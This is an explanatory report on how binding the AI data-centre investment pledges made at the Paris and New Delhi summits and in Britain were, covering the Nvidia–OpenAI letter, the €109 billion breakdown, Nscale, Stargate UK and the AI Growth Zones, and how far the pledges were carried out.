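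| Letter of intent | Set out the main terms of a deal it means to negotiate | Usually nobody, except on side terms such as confidentiality | Press releases; risk warnings in company filings |
| Final investment decision | Had its board approve the project and release the money | Nobody outside the company | Stock-exchange announcements, calls with investors |
| Signed purchase or lease contract | Promised to pay for chips, buildings or power | The supplier, landlord or lender | Notes to the accounts; the supplier's order backlog |
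| Money spent | Paid | Nobody needs to | Cash-flow statements; the building site |

As with agreements between governments, whether a memorandum or letter is binding depends more on its wording than its title. In January 1984 Getty Oil announced an agreement in principle on a takeover by Pennzoil and others, then accepted a higher offer from Texaco. A Texas jury decided that Getty and Pennzoil had already meant to be bound, and ordered Texaco to pay Pennzoil more than $10 billion for interfering with the deal. Texaco eventually settled for $3 billion. Lawyers now usually state in a letter of intent that it is not binding.

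The later stages can happen in a different order. A company may order transformers before its board approves the project, because they take years to arrive. A contract is still firmer than a board's decision, since the board can reverse its decision at its next meeting, but the company can get out of a contract only by paying or with the supplier's consent. The higher the cancellation fee, the firmer the contract. If a company can cancel a $10 billion order for a fee of 5%, it has firmly committed only $500 million. A contract's firmness also depends on who signed it. Companies often build through a project company that owns little else, and a supplier with a claim against that project company may recover nothing unless the parent has guaranteed the debt.

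The minister who announces a pledge usually can't enforce it at any stage. A government gains some leverage over the company only by attaching conditions to something the company wants, such as a grant it must repay if it never builds. India offers a 21-year tax holiday to firms that provide cloud services from data centres in the country, according to NDTV's *Over $200 Billion In AI-Related Investment In 2 Years*. The tax holiday rewards companies that build but doesn't require them to.

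Planning files and grid connections are useful evidence for projects whose contracts are private. An applicant for planning permission has to name a site and describe the buildings, details that a press release can leave out. But a developer that gets permission doesn't have to build, and it can ask for grid connections in several places for a single data centre.

In a press release of 30 January 2026, *Rencontres des Centres de données*, the French ministry for AI and digital affairs said data-centre developers were seeking 28.6 gigawatts of power. Projects accounting for only 5.8 gigawatts, about a fifth, had both a secured site and commitments on a grid connection. These figures aren't limited to projects from the Paris summit, so they don't mean that a fifth of the €109 billion was firm.

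In the January press release, the ministry said that more than 75% of thirteen developers had secured a site or were securing one. Two and a half weeks earlier, the minister, Anne Le Hénanff, had told a parliamentary committee that 75% of the twelve main projects had "already secured" their sites, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires économiques* (2026). A developer still negotiating with a landowner counts towards the press release's figure but not the minister's.

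### What listed companies disclose

A publicly traded company has to publish accounts, and these are better evidence than its announcements. In the United States, the cash-flow statement shows capital expenditure, the money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The notes to the accounts cover part of what the company has promised to spend later, including large purchase obligations and signed leases that have not yet begun. Such a lease goes on the balance sheet only when the landlord makes the building available, so a company can be committed to many years of data-centre rent that doesn't yet appear among its liabilities.

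In 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, stopped requiring companies to list their contractual obligations in a single table, so a reader may have to collect the figures from several notes to the accounts. If the buyer isn't listed but the supplier is, the supplier's accounts can help, because they report revenue that is under contract but not yet earned.

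These figures are hard to use for checking a summit pledge because they are usually worldwide totals. Microsoft discloses how much rent it owes on leases that haven't begun, but not how much of that is for buildings in India. Private companies and state funds, which made some of the largest pledges in Paris, generally disclose less.

#### The legal protection for plans

A 1995 American statute shields forecasts and plans ("forward-looking statements") in lawsuits by investors. Even if a company leaves out the warnings that normally earn this protection, investors must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. The protection doesn't cover false statements about the present, such as claiming to have signed a contract that doesn't exist, and it doesn't stop the SEC from bringing its own case.

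This protection makes sense, because companies would tell investors much less about their plans if every abandoned plan led to a lawsuit. But it depends on the warnings, and a minister who adds a company's plan to a national total doesn't repeat them.

### The Nvidia and OpenAI letter

The best-known example of a pledge that was not firm was made outside the summits. On 22 September 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent to build data centres with a capacity of at least 10 gigawatts, roughly the peak electricity demand of New York City. NVIDIA (2025) wrote that it "intends to invest up to $100 billion" in OpenAI in steps, as each gigawatt came into operation, or no more than $10 billion per gigawatt. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026. The companies expected to settle the details "in the coming weeks".

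The announcement's wording left Nvidia largely free to decide whether to invest and how much. Nvidia said only that it "intends" to invest, and "up to" set a maximum but no minimum. The investment was to be made in steps, with each payment depending on what OpenAI built. The press release ends with a paragraph that invokes the 1995 statute, and the first item on its list of forward-looking statements is Nvidia's intent to invest the $100 billion.

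The qualifications soon disappeared from some of the coverage. Two months later, Newsio (2025) described a "historic agreement" under which Nvidia "would invest $100 billion". But the same article quotes Nvidia's quarterly report of 19 November, in which the company warned that there was "no assurance that we will enter into definitive agreements" with OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told an investor conference on 2 December that the two companies still hadn't completed a definitive agreement.

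At the end of January 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the plan had stalled after some people inside Nvidia expressed doubts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the suggestion that he was unhappy with OpenAI "nonsense". But he told reporters in Taipei that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026, *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’*). He said OpenAI had "invited" Nvidia to invest up to that sum, and Nvidia would decide one step at a time.

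Huang was right about the law, but his account of the invitation is harder to reconcile with the press release, which presents the $100 billion as Nvidia's own intention and doesn't mention an invitation. Readers who took the announcement for a promise misread it, partly because of how Nvidia worded it.

By the end of February, Nvidia had agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI as part of a $110 billion funding round, alongside $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from SoftBank, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round*. The deal came with 5 gigawatts of capacity, half the figure in the letter, according to the headline of Converge Digest's *OpenAI Raises $110B, Locks in 5 GW of NVIDIA AI Capacity* (2026). The letter did lead to a large investment, and the February round didn't rule out more. But a total that included the letter's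 full $100 billion in September would have been $70 billion too high five months later.

The deal also carries a risk of double counting. OpenAI is a major buyer of Nvidia's chips, so some of the money Nvidia invests is likely to come back to it as sales. A total that includes both Nvidia's investment in OpenAI and OpenAI's spending on data centres counts some of the same dollars twice. Wu and Lichtenberg report that investors worry such circular deals prop up demand artificially.

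### Binding, but to whom

Nvidia has also made a binding promise of similar size. In its report for the quarter ending 26 July 2026, it disclosed a guaranty for a 4.25-gigawatt data-centre project in Piketon, Ohio. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* (2026) reports that the guaranty covers data-centre, power and transmission costs, and that Nvidia's total liability under this and related guaranties is capped at $105 billion.

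Nvidia's $105 billion commitment is a residual value guaranty, in which one company promises another that an asset will still be worth an agreed amount at a later date and pays the shortfall if it isn't. The $105 billion is the most Nvidia could owe, and it may owe nothing if the assets hold their value. Adding that sum to an investment total would be as misleading as adding the $100 billion from Nvidia's letter of intent with OpenAI. However, the holder of the guaranty can take Nvidia to court, while OpenAI could do little with the letter.

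Contracts like this are far more binding than anything the AI companies agreed to in Seoul or New Delhi, but the duties they create are to suppliers, landlords and lenders. If Nvidia failed to pay under the Ohio guaranty, neither the people of Piketon nor anyone worried about the models that will run there would have a claim under it. A typical supply contract or lease sets a price, a quantity, a delivery date and the consequences of paying late, but no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Nvidia's announcement with OpenAI described the planned capacity as a step "on the path to deploying superintelligence". It had no safety condition either, and the word "safe" appears in it only in the legal phrase "safe harbor".

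The parties to an investment contract could add safety terms. A bank could refuse to lend to a developer without an outside audit, much as banks already require borrowers to insure their buildings. Until lenders do so, even a firm investment contract does nothing to strengthen a safety promise, and describing a summit as having produced firm investment and soft safety promises wrongly implies that the two differ only in strength.

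A firm investment commitment may make a safety promise harder to keep. Suppose a developer owes $12 billion a year for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it. If its safety tests suggest holding back a new model for three months, it still owes $3 billion for those months, possibly with less revenue to cover it. These payments increase the gain from breaking the safety promise, so the promise is less credible unless the consequences of being caught also become more serious. The developer can reduce this pressure by using the same chips to serve its older models or by renting them to someone else, but it still has less room to wait than a company without large fixed payments.

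### How New Delhi reached $200 billion and $250 billion

Adding up pledges makes sense only if they cover the same period, place and kind of spending. The pledges in the New Delhi totals don't, and officials and reporters also disagreed about what the totals were.

The $200 billion figure dates from 17 February 2026, the second day of the summit. In the minister's own words, as ANI quoted them in Babushahi's *Over $200 billion AI investment expected in 2 years, asserts Minister Vaishnaw* (2026), "There is an expectation of more than 200 billion dollars" over the next two years. The Press Information Bureau text of the same day has the same forecast. Other reports differ on nearly every detail:

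- Zee Business' *AI Mission 2.0 in pipeline, $200+ billion AI investment expected* has both "$200+ billion" in two years, in its headline, and "up to $200 billion" over two to three years, in its text.
- Roy (2026), in *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment*, writes that India was "hoping" for as much as $200 billion over "the next few years", all of it for data centres.
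- Kariappa (2026), in *India to See Over $200 Billion in AI Investments*, describes an expected inflow across several layers of the AI industry, and warns that it is "not a single cheque being signed today".

The direct quotation is the strongest evidence, so the figure is best read as a forecast of more than $200 billion in two years. Roy's version came from an email interview in which the minister may have been less definite about the period.

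#### Checking the forecast against the pledges

Two days after the forecast, Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years. Its rival Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035. If each company spends its money evenly, and Adani's pledge runs for the ten years from 2026 to 2035, their spending over two years comes to

(2 ÷ 7) × $110 billion + (2 ÷ 10) × $100 billion ≈ $51 billion.

That is about a quarter of $200 billion. The two companies would have to spend 95% of their pledges in the first two years to supply the whole amount themselves.

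Other investors made pledges too, and the same method gives a share for each of the larger ones that came with a period:

| Pledge | Full sum | Period | Even share over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | $110 billion | Seven years | $31.4 billion |
| Adani | $100 billion | By 2035, taken as ten years | $20 billion |
| Amazon | $35 billion | By 2030, taken as five years | $14 billion |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion | Four years | $8.8 billion |
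| Google | $15 billion | Five years | $6 billion |
| General Catalyst, a venture capital firm | $5 billion | Five years | $2 billion |
| Total | $282.5 billion | | $82.2 billion |

Another venture capital firm, Lightspeed, announced $10 billion. The Morung Express gives no period for it, but even if Lightspeed spent all of it within two years, the total would be $92 billion, less than half the forecast.

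Assuming that spending is spread evenly is generous for the early years, since a company has to find land, permits and power before it fills a building with expensive chips. An investor that already has buildings could move faster. The table also leaves out smaller pledges and investors who announced nothing. Because the minister made his forecast before Reliance's pledge, he may have been relying on projects that never made the news. The calculation shows that the pledges usually printed beside his forecast fall well short of supporting it, though it doesn't prove him wrong. Nolan writes that India's own conglomerates "likely make up a large part" of the $200 billion, which is true of their full pledges but much less so of what they would spend in two years.

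According to NDTV, companies had "committed" $70 billion of the $200 billion and announced a further $90 billion, which leaves $40 billion that was neither. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had pledged a total of $67.5 billion before the summit, and Roy reports that the $200 billion includes those pledges. They probably make up most or all of the $70 billion. If so, "committed" means a company's public plan for the next four or five years, which is much weaker than a signed contract.

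#### The rival total

On 20 February, the day after Reliance's announcement, Vaishnaw raised the figure, saying commitments had "already crossed $250 billion", according to Reuters' *Tech giants pledge investments worth billions of dollars to India*. The same article put the pledges for AI infrastructure at more than $200 billion. Deccan Chronicle explains that the $250 billion covers computing capacity, data centres, digital connections and power systems.

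The two totals probably measure different things. The $200 billion is a forecast of the investment that will arrive within two years. The $250 billion appears to be a sum of pledges at face value, regardless of how many years they cover. Reliance and Adani alone account for $210 billion of it, assuming that the minister counted both in full. It is hard to believe both figures, because investors would have to deliver four-fifths of the pledged money by early 2028, even though some of the pledges run as late as 2035.

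In its closing statement of 2 March, the government went back to "over $200 billion", now spread across infrastructure, AI models, hardware and applications. This total is smaller than the $250 billion even though it covers more kinds of spending.

#### Old pledges and wider regions

Companies had announced some of the investments before the summit. Google announced its $15 billion plan in October 2025, but Tech Wire Asia (2026) lists it among the summit's announcements without mentioning the earlier date. The article does say that Microsoft only "reiterated" its $17.5 billion plan, which dates from December. A company may fairly repeat a plan it still intends to carry out, but it is a mistake to credit the summit with that plan, because additional investment means spending that would not have happened, or not in India, without the event.

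Microsoft also said it was on pace to invest $50 billion across the global South by 2030, a figure that includes its $17.5 billion pledge for India. Adding both figures to an Indian total would overstate Microsoft's Indian pledge by $50 billion, almost three times the amount of the pledge.

A single data centre can also lead to two pledges. If TCS counts what it pays to build its data centres and OpenAI, their first customer, counts what it pays to use them, the total is larger than the amount invested in the buildings.

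Even an accurate total for spending on Indian data centres would overstate how much money stays in India, because the most advanced AI chips are imported. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips and servers. The correct investment figure is $10 billion, but builders, electricians and suppliers in India share at most $4 billion. India also gets the use of the chips, which may be worth more to it than the construction work.

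### What made up the €109 billion in Paris

In Paris, Macron gave a single total and most of the large investors were named, so the total is easier to break down into individual pledges. *FACTBOX-Details of 110 billion euros in investment pledges at France's AI summit* (Stargardter, 2025) lists many of them, using information from the president's office and the companies. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds Bpifrance, a French public investment bank, and gives the range for the United Arab Emirates' pledge.

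| Investor | Sum | Conditions and period |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, beginning with the Abu Dhabi fund MGX | €30–50 billion | "In the years ahead", with no end date |
| Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager | €20 billion | Over five years |
| Bpifrance | €10 billion | Public money |
| Fluidstack, an AI cloud company | €10 billion | First phase of a supercomputer; only a memorandum of understanding |
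| Amazon | €6 billion | By 2031; includes at least €1.2 billion pledged in May 2024 |
| Digital Realty, a data-centre owner | Up to €6 billion | A total that "could reach" this sum |
| Apollo, an American asset manager | About €4.8 billion | $5 billion for energy projects related to AI |
| Equinix, a data-centre company | €0.63 billion | Part of a €0.75 billion pledge |
| Total | €87–107 billion | |

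These pledges add up to close to €109 billion only if the UAE invests the full €50 billion, so the president's office almost certainly counted the top of the range. If it had counted €30 billion instead, the announced total would have been €89 billion, or 18% less. Uncertainty about any other investor matters far less. If Equinix withdrew, for example, the total would fall by well under 1%.

Even with the UAE at €50 billion, the list leaves only about €1.5 billion for all other pledges, including those from the French telecoms company Iliad and Mistral's plan for what it called the largest supercomputer in Europe. This seems too little, so the president's office may have left some items out, counted others at less than full value, or adjusted for projects that two investors share.

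Macron used firmer language than the pledges justified. In his speech of 10 February, he said that the €109 billion would be "confirmed for France for the years to come" (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). Yet Fluidstack had signed only a memorandum, and Firstpost's *President Macron reveals private sector investment of 109 billion euros* (2025) describes Brookfield's €20 billion as "intentions" and the UAE's €50 billion as what the financing "might total". The Tunisian magazine Managers (2025) then left out this uncertainty and reported that MGX had announced a €50 billion investment.

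He also called all of it private investment, both French and foreign. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand's *AI Summit For Action Day 1* describes it as "supported by both public and private investors" in one passage and as private in another. The first description is better, because €10 billion came from Bpifrance, which belongs largely to the French state, and the biggest pledge, €50 billion, came from the UAE through a fund with close ties to its government. Together these make up 55% of the total. The Emirati money is still foreign capital that French taxpayers don't have to provide, but when the French government counts the Bpifrance money as private investment, it is partly taking credit for attracting its own money.

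The description of the spending narrowed over time. Macron had spoken of data centres and partnerships with large French companies. Eleven months later, Le Hénanff told the parliamentary committee that companies had announced €109 billion for data centres. But according to Managers, only €15 billion of Brookfield's €20 billion was for data centres, and Apollo's money was for energy.

Macron compared the €109 billion total to Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre plan that OpenAI and its partners had announced the month before, and said it was "the same ratio". By population this is about right, since the United States has five times as many people as France and €109 billion was then worth $112 billion. But Stargate was planned over four years, while the French total had no end date and included pledges that ran to 2031. Stargate was also a stated ambition, so the match between the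 totals is weak evidence of how much either country would build.

Later announcements can inflate the total again. At a later Choose France summit, where the French government courts foreign investors, Brookfield raised its plan from €20 billion to €30 billion, according to Euronext. Only €10 billion of that is new, so adding the full €30 billion to the Paris total would count the original pledge twice. MGX and Bpifrance said they would soon choose a second AI site, worth about €7.5 billion. That could be extra investment or part of the money both had already promised in Paris.

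## Whether announced AI investments were carried out

Follow-through is the extent to which a promise was carried out on time and in the promised form. An outsider can check follow-through on a data centre by looking for a planning application, a change of owner in the land register, a grid connection, builders on the site and, eventually, running chips. Britain is the best-documented case, because journalists and campaigners there have searched the registers, filed freedom of information requests and sometimes visited the sites.

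The main British pledges were announced outside the AI summits, in a government plan of January 2025 and during Donald Trump's state visit that September. But ministers presented them like the totals in Paris and New Delhi, as large sums that the companies themselves had reported.

### The scaffolding yard in Essex

In March 2026 the Guardian published an investigation by Aisha Down of what it called "phantom investments". Down compared the UK government's claims with planning and land records and visited a site. The claims included £14 billion of private commitments in the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026), which summarises the findings, that figure came from the companies' own reports and nobody had audited it.

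Nscale, a young British company that builds data centres and rents out computing power, planned a supercomputer in Loughton, Essex. It was due to open by the end of 2026, with 23,040 Nvidia chips running by early 2027. In 2025 Nscale said it had "confirmed" its British investment by buying the site, but the land records still listed a different company as the owner. Down found a working scaffolding yard there and no evidence that construction had started. The government had also issued a press release about a £1.9 billion investment contract with Nscale, although no one had signed such a contract.

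The Guardian also looked into "two new datacentres" from CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips. These turned out to be space in existing buildings.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is responsible for AI policy, replied that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". Ministers had nonetheless used the figures as evidence that their policy was working. There are reasons not to audit them: the money is private, the companies answer to their own shareholders, and auditing every foreign investor would require many staff. Even without an audit, the government could attribute the figures to the companies that supplied them.

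The unsigned contract is the most damaging finding, because no later construction can make the press release accurate. The CoreWeave finding is weaker evidence that promised money went unspent. Chips and servers can account for more than half the cost of an AI data centre, so a company could spend everything it promised without putting up a building. Even so, the phrase "new datacentres" was misleading to readers who expected construction jobs.

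Land records can also lag behind a purchase, because a buyer can sign a contract months before the sale is complete and the registry takes time to record a new owner. Nscale may therefore have had a firm right to the land when it said it had bought it. A site visit shows only the state of the site that day, and builders can move fast once they have power and permits. Even so, a supercomputer is unlikely to open by December on a site that was still a scaffolding yard in March.

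Similar methods work on much smaller claims. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism and the Manchester Mill, a local news outlet, investigated a company that had presented plans for a £50 million AI data centre in Salford (TBIJ, 2026). The company's website listed the centre as already online, but the reporters found an empty retail unit, and Salford council had never received a relevant planning application. The claim was one company's sales pitch and not part of a government total, but a guest at the launch in KPMG's Manchester office would have had little reason to doubt it.

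### How Loughton lost Microsoft

In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to lease computing capacity at the Loughton site, which Keir Starmer, then prime minister, called the "largest UK sovereign AI data centre". The Telegraph reported in October 2026 that Microsoft had pulled out. Dina (2026), in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*, adds that the authorities had told Nscale not to expect grid power until the 2030s.

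Microsoft confirmed its withdrawal on 19 October. A spokesperson said the decision "relates to a single site" and that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with Nscale (AFP, *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Nscale blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue" and said it was still committed to Loughton and was looking at other sources of power and other British sites.

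That explanation is plausible and answers part of the Guardian's criticism, since an investor has little reason to clear a site that won't have electricity for years. But the wait for power undermines the original announcement, which gave an opening date. Before repeating that date, a minister could have asked the company for its grid connection offer, the document in which a network operator sets out the connection date and the work required. If Nscale had no such offer, it was only hoping to open on that date, but it deserves more sympathy if it had one and the operator later changed the connection date.

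Nscale had plenty of business elsewhere. The Next Web reports that the company invested €695 million in Portugal to supply 66,000 Nvidia chips to a Microsoft data-centre campus in Sines. Anthropic agreed in August 2026 to spend $45 billion on Nscale's computing power over six years, according to Dina. A person familiar with the matter told AFP that Loughton was only a small part of Microsoft's agreements with Nscale.

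Nscale is also running late outside Britain. Its flagship site in Norway was six months behind schedule in October, with 6.4 of a planned 30 megawatts running. Norway has plentiful hydroelectric power, so British electricity prices and London's grid can't explain that delay. A smaller British project with BT and Nvidia is going ahead. It will provide up to 14 megawatts at three existing BT sites, which avoids finding land and building from scratch.

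### Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK on 16 September 2025, with Nvidia and Nscale as partners. The government presented it as part of a £31 billion package of technology investment. According to The Next Web, up to 8,000 Nvidia chips were promised in north-east England by the first quarter of 2026, and up to 31,000 over time.

OpenAI had promised less than that. In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), it said it "will explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in that quarter. Offtake here means buying computing power from data centres that Nscale builds. OpenAI could have kept this promise by considering the purchase and deciding against it. The announcement described the larger number only as a "potential". It also gave no sum of money, so we can't tell from it how much of the £31 billion depended on the project.

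On 9 April 2026, nine days after the quarter ended, OpenAI said it was pausing Stargate UK. According to its statement in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company would "continue to explore Stargate UK" and move forward when conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy made long-term investment possible. AFP later wrote that OpenAI had withdrawn. A pause and a withdrawal may differ little in practice, since OpenAI gave no date for resuming.

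In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key Stargate UK site before the announcement. Nobody had applied for planning permission for the project at Cobalt Park, the main site near Newcastle, or begun construction there. The lack of a planning application matters more than the lack of a visit, because a visit may leave no record and OpenAI was to be a customer rather than the builder. However, Cobalt Park already has data-centre buildings, and a first batch of chips might have fitted into one of them.

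OpenAI's reasons are real but do not fully explain the pause. Industrial electricity costs about four times as much in Britain as in the United States, and the government had not settled how copyright law applies to AI training. Both were already true when OpenAI announced the project, so they better explain why a company might not build in Britain than why OpenAI changed its mind after seven months. Bloomberg connects the pause to OpenAI's wider effort to cut planned spending before a stock-market listing. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* also suggests that broader uncertainties may have driven the decision, and notes that the plan rested on a memorandum of understanding with the government.

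The Stargate UK case is therefore hard to judge. OpenAI completely missed the target described in the coverage, but it had itself said only that it would explore the idea, which it did before putting it aside.

### What the £20 billion for the North East measured

Cobalt Park lies in the North East AI Growth Zone, one of five areas the government has chosen for very large data centres, where it offers faster grid connections and cheaper electricity. When the government announced the zone in September 2025, it said the zone was set to attract up to £20 billion in investment.

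Spotlight on Corruption, a British anti-corruption charity, spent a year investigating the zones. It sent 40 freedom of information requests to 18 government agencies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Says Senior UK Officials Met 137 Businesses, No Environmental Groups* (2026). The charity requested investment figures and details of meetings between July 2024 and June 2026. It published *Zoned Out* on 27 October 2026.

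*Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that, according to DSIT, the £20 billion was an estimate of the additional investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, and no investor had committed it. The writer advised on the report and is a critic of the zones, but this account came from the department.

An official can estimate the cost of filling a site with data centres without speaking to any investor. Suppose a site has 1,000 megawatts of power available and building a data centre costs £10 million per megawatt. Construction to use all the power would cost £10 billion, and including the chips might make the total several times higher. The estimate stays the same even if no company builds there. It is useful for planning a grid connection, but it isn't an investment pledge, even a soft one.

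The zone may not have caused the investment that was coming, either. Ten large data centres in the region received planning permission in March 2025, six months before the government created the zone, and EuropeanPowell writes that no others were planned. He concludes that the zone added nothing in practice. This is slightly overstated, because cheaper power or an earlier grid connection could help get a permitted project built. The UK Government bases its case on these benefits. In a policy paper, it estimated that its reforms could shorten the wait for power by up to five years and save a 500-megawatt data centre up to £80 million a year on electricity. It also expected them to unlock up to £100 billion of investment.

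Planning decisions provide a separate check on the zones. Search Acumen, a property data company, used a freedom of information request to obtain figures for Culham in Oxfordshire, which became the first zone in January 2025. South Oxfordshire granted one relevant planning permission that year, compared with five in 2024, according to Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests*. The numbers are too small to establish a decline, and one permission for a very large campus could matter more than five for small ones, but the figures don't support the claim that the zone quickly sped up building.

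#### Where the job figures came from

The figure for promised jobs had a similar origin. Foxglove (2026), a technology campaign group that worked with the *Financial Times* on the figures, reports that the government claimed 4,000 jobs for a data-centre campus in Northumberland. When the chair of a parliamentary committee asked for the source, the government named the county council. According to EuropeanPowell, DSIT later acknowledged to Foxglove that the estimates came from the developer.

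DSIT said it had reused the figure for the South Wales zone and scaled it down to get 3,400 jobs for Lanarkshire in Scotland. A council there later claimed 7,000. The government commissioned an outside estimate only for North Wales.

A minister said that 1,600 of the North East jobs would be direct, 1,200 of them in construction. That leaves 400 permanent jobs at ten data centres, or about 40 at each. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library paper (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), also gives a figure of 400 for the £10 billion campus in Blyth, which is £25 million of investment per permanent on-site job. The larger totals may include jobs at suppliers and in local shops, so the breakdown doesn't prove them false, but a resident who heard "4,000 jobs" probably expected far more than 400 permanent ones.

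#### Who met the officials

Spotlight on Corruption's most widely reported finding is that senior officials and ministers who worked on the policy met 137 businesses, two community groups and no environmental organisations. Businesses or their trade associations accounted for 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups about data centres. Both community groups got their meeting after the government had decided to put a zone in their area.

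These counts don't show whether any money arrived. Some imbalance is to be expected, since only companies can say what they would build and when, but the government was taking figures from the same companies and rarely spoke to anyone likely to question those figures. According to EuropeanPowell, in the three months before the government published its detailed plan for the zones in November 2025, all 30 outside organisations that ministers met about AI infrastructure were businesses.

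A government spokesperson told the Guardian that officials meet these companies to make sure that data centres bring jobs and other benefits. The spokesperson said the government also wanted to work with environmental groups and communities and would "welcome opportunities to hear their views", and that for most projects councils consider the benefits to a community through local planning. In the remarks Bot Mutiny reports, the spokesperson does not defend the £20 billion.

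The count covers only ministers and the two highest ranks of the civil service, so it leaves out environmental groups' meetings with more junior officials. It also leaves out many meetings between companies and the prime minister's advisers, who don't have to disclose as much. Officials blacked out much of the minutes from a December 2024 meeting with Nscale and Brookfield. Freedom of information requests can only produce records that exist and that the department agrees to release.

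### France: permits, power and a second round of pledges

Most of the money promised in Paris in February 2025 was for projects that take years to build. At the end of 2026, an outsider can therefore check whether the projects have sites, permits and power, but is unlikely to find many finished buildings.

The project that the UAE's fund MGX is developing with Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia is one of the easiest to follow because it has a named site at Fouju, south-east of Paris. In May 2025 the partners presented plans for 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, with construction from the second half of 2026 and the first operations in 2028. The first phase was worth about €8.5 billion. MGX and Bpifrance were also looking for a second site, worth €7.5 billion. Together these come to about €16 billion, less than a third of the €50 billion from the UAE that the Paris total seems to include. The Emirati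 portion is smaller still because the partners share the cost. The pledge had no end date, so the rest may still follow and cannot be called late.

Brookfield's main project, through its data-centre company Data4, is a campus of up to a gigawatt near Cambrai in northern France. Brookfield has increased its plan to €30 billion, which is evidence that it had not lost interest, though this is still a plan.

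Electricity is a more promising part of the French case. France exported a record 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported in 2024, thanks to its nuclear plants. A gigawatt of data centres running at full power all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours. The 5.8 gigawatts of projects that had both a secured site and grid commitments in January 2026 would therefore use at most

5.8 × 8.76 ≈ 51 terawatt-hours a year,

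which fits within the surplus. The full 28.6 gigawatts that developers were asking for would use about 250 terawatt-hours, more than half of all the electricity France consumes in a year. Data centres don't usually run at full power, but even at two-thirds of it the total would be far above the surplus. Many of those projects will never be built, or will have to wait for new power stations.

A record of sites and money spent also measures progress better than a new announcement does. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, has since announced €75 billion for France, more than two-thirds of the Paris total. This pledge is separate, and SoftBank isn't on Stargardter's list of the Paris investors. Adding the €75 billion to the €109 billion pledged in Paris would give €184 billion, which would suggest progress even if no Paris project had advanced. The two sums need separate records of sites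 and money spent.

### India: too early for most pledges, but not for the forecast

As of December 2026, less than ten months have passed since the New Delhi summit. Reliance's and Adani's pledges run for years, so neither company could have broken its promise yet. The useful evidence is whether they have met early milestones.

When Reliance announced its plan, it said construction had begun at Jamnagar in Gujarat and that more than 120 megawatts would come online in the second half of 2026. Even if Reliance meets that date, it will have made only a small start on its seven-year, $110 billion plan. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has put the cost of an AI data centre at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, so 120 megawatts filled with the newest chips would cost roughly $6 billion to $7 billion. To reach $110 billion in seven years, Reliance has to spend an average of nearly $16 billion a year,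 though probably less at the start.

The Indian government's forecast is easier to test because it covers only two years. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion by early 2028. Forty per cent of that time has passed, so at an even pace about $80 billion should already have arrived. For comparison, foreign direct investment in India across all industries was about $81 billion in the financial year that ended in March 2025, before subtracting what investors took out.

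The comparison isn't exact, because much of the expected money is Indian and would never appear in foreign investment statistics, and because the minister didn't promise an even pace. But for the forecast to come true, spending on AI alone would have to reach a level that foreign investment in the whole Indian economy has seldom reached, and keep growing. If that were happening, it should show up in imports of servers and chips, in the listed companies' accounts and in applications for power.

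### How often announced projects get built

Indian states hold investment summits to compete for business. Gujarat began its Vibrant Gujarat summits in 2003, and other states copied them. At Gujarat's 2011 summit, companies signed more than 8,000 memoranda of understanding worth over 20 trillion rupees, about $450 billion at the time. The state's economic review for 2011–12 recorded investment of about 298 billion rupees, or 1.4% of the promised sum. About 250 of the memoranda, or 3%, had led to projects.

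A review that soon after a summit misses every factory that takes longer to build, so 1.4% underestimates what eventually arrived. State officials have claimed much higher rates for earlier summits by counting projects, including some still under way, instead of money. If nine small workshops open and one steel plant doesn't, the success rate can be 90% by number and 10% by value. A national AI total is a sum of money, so the rate by value is the one that matters, and it depends heavily on a few very large investors.

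The best-known American case is Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer. In July 2017 it announced at the White House that it would invest $10 billion in a display factory in Wisconsin and create up to 13,000 jobs. In 2021 it signed a new agreement with the state for $672 million and 1,454 jobs, less than 7% of the original investment and about 11% of the jobs. Wisconsin avoided paying most of its tax credits because it had tied them to actual hiring and investment, but local governments had already spent heavily on land and roads for the factory.

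Grid applications offer a larger sample. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tracks applications to connect power plants to American grids. Only about a seventh of the capacity proposed between 2000 and 2018 was running by the end of 2023, and developers had withdrawn most of the rest. An application costs money and requires technical details, so it is a stronger sign of commitment than a press release. However, power-plant developers, like data-centre developers, may apply in several places for one project.

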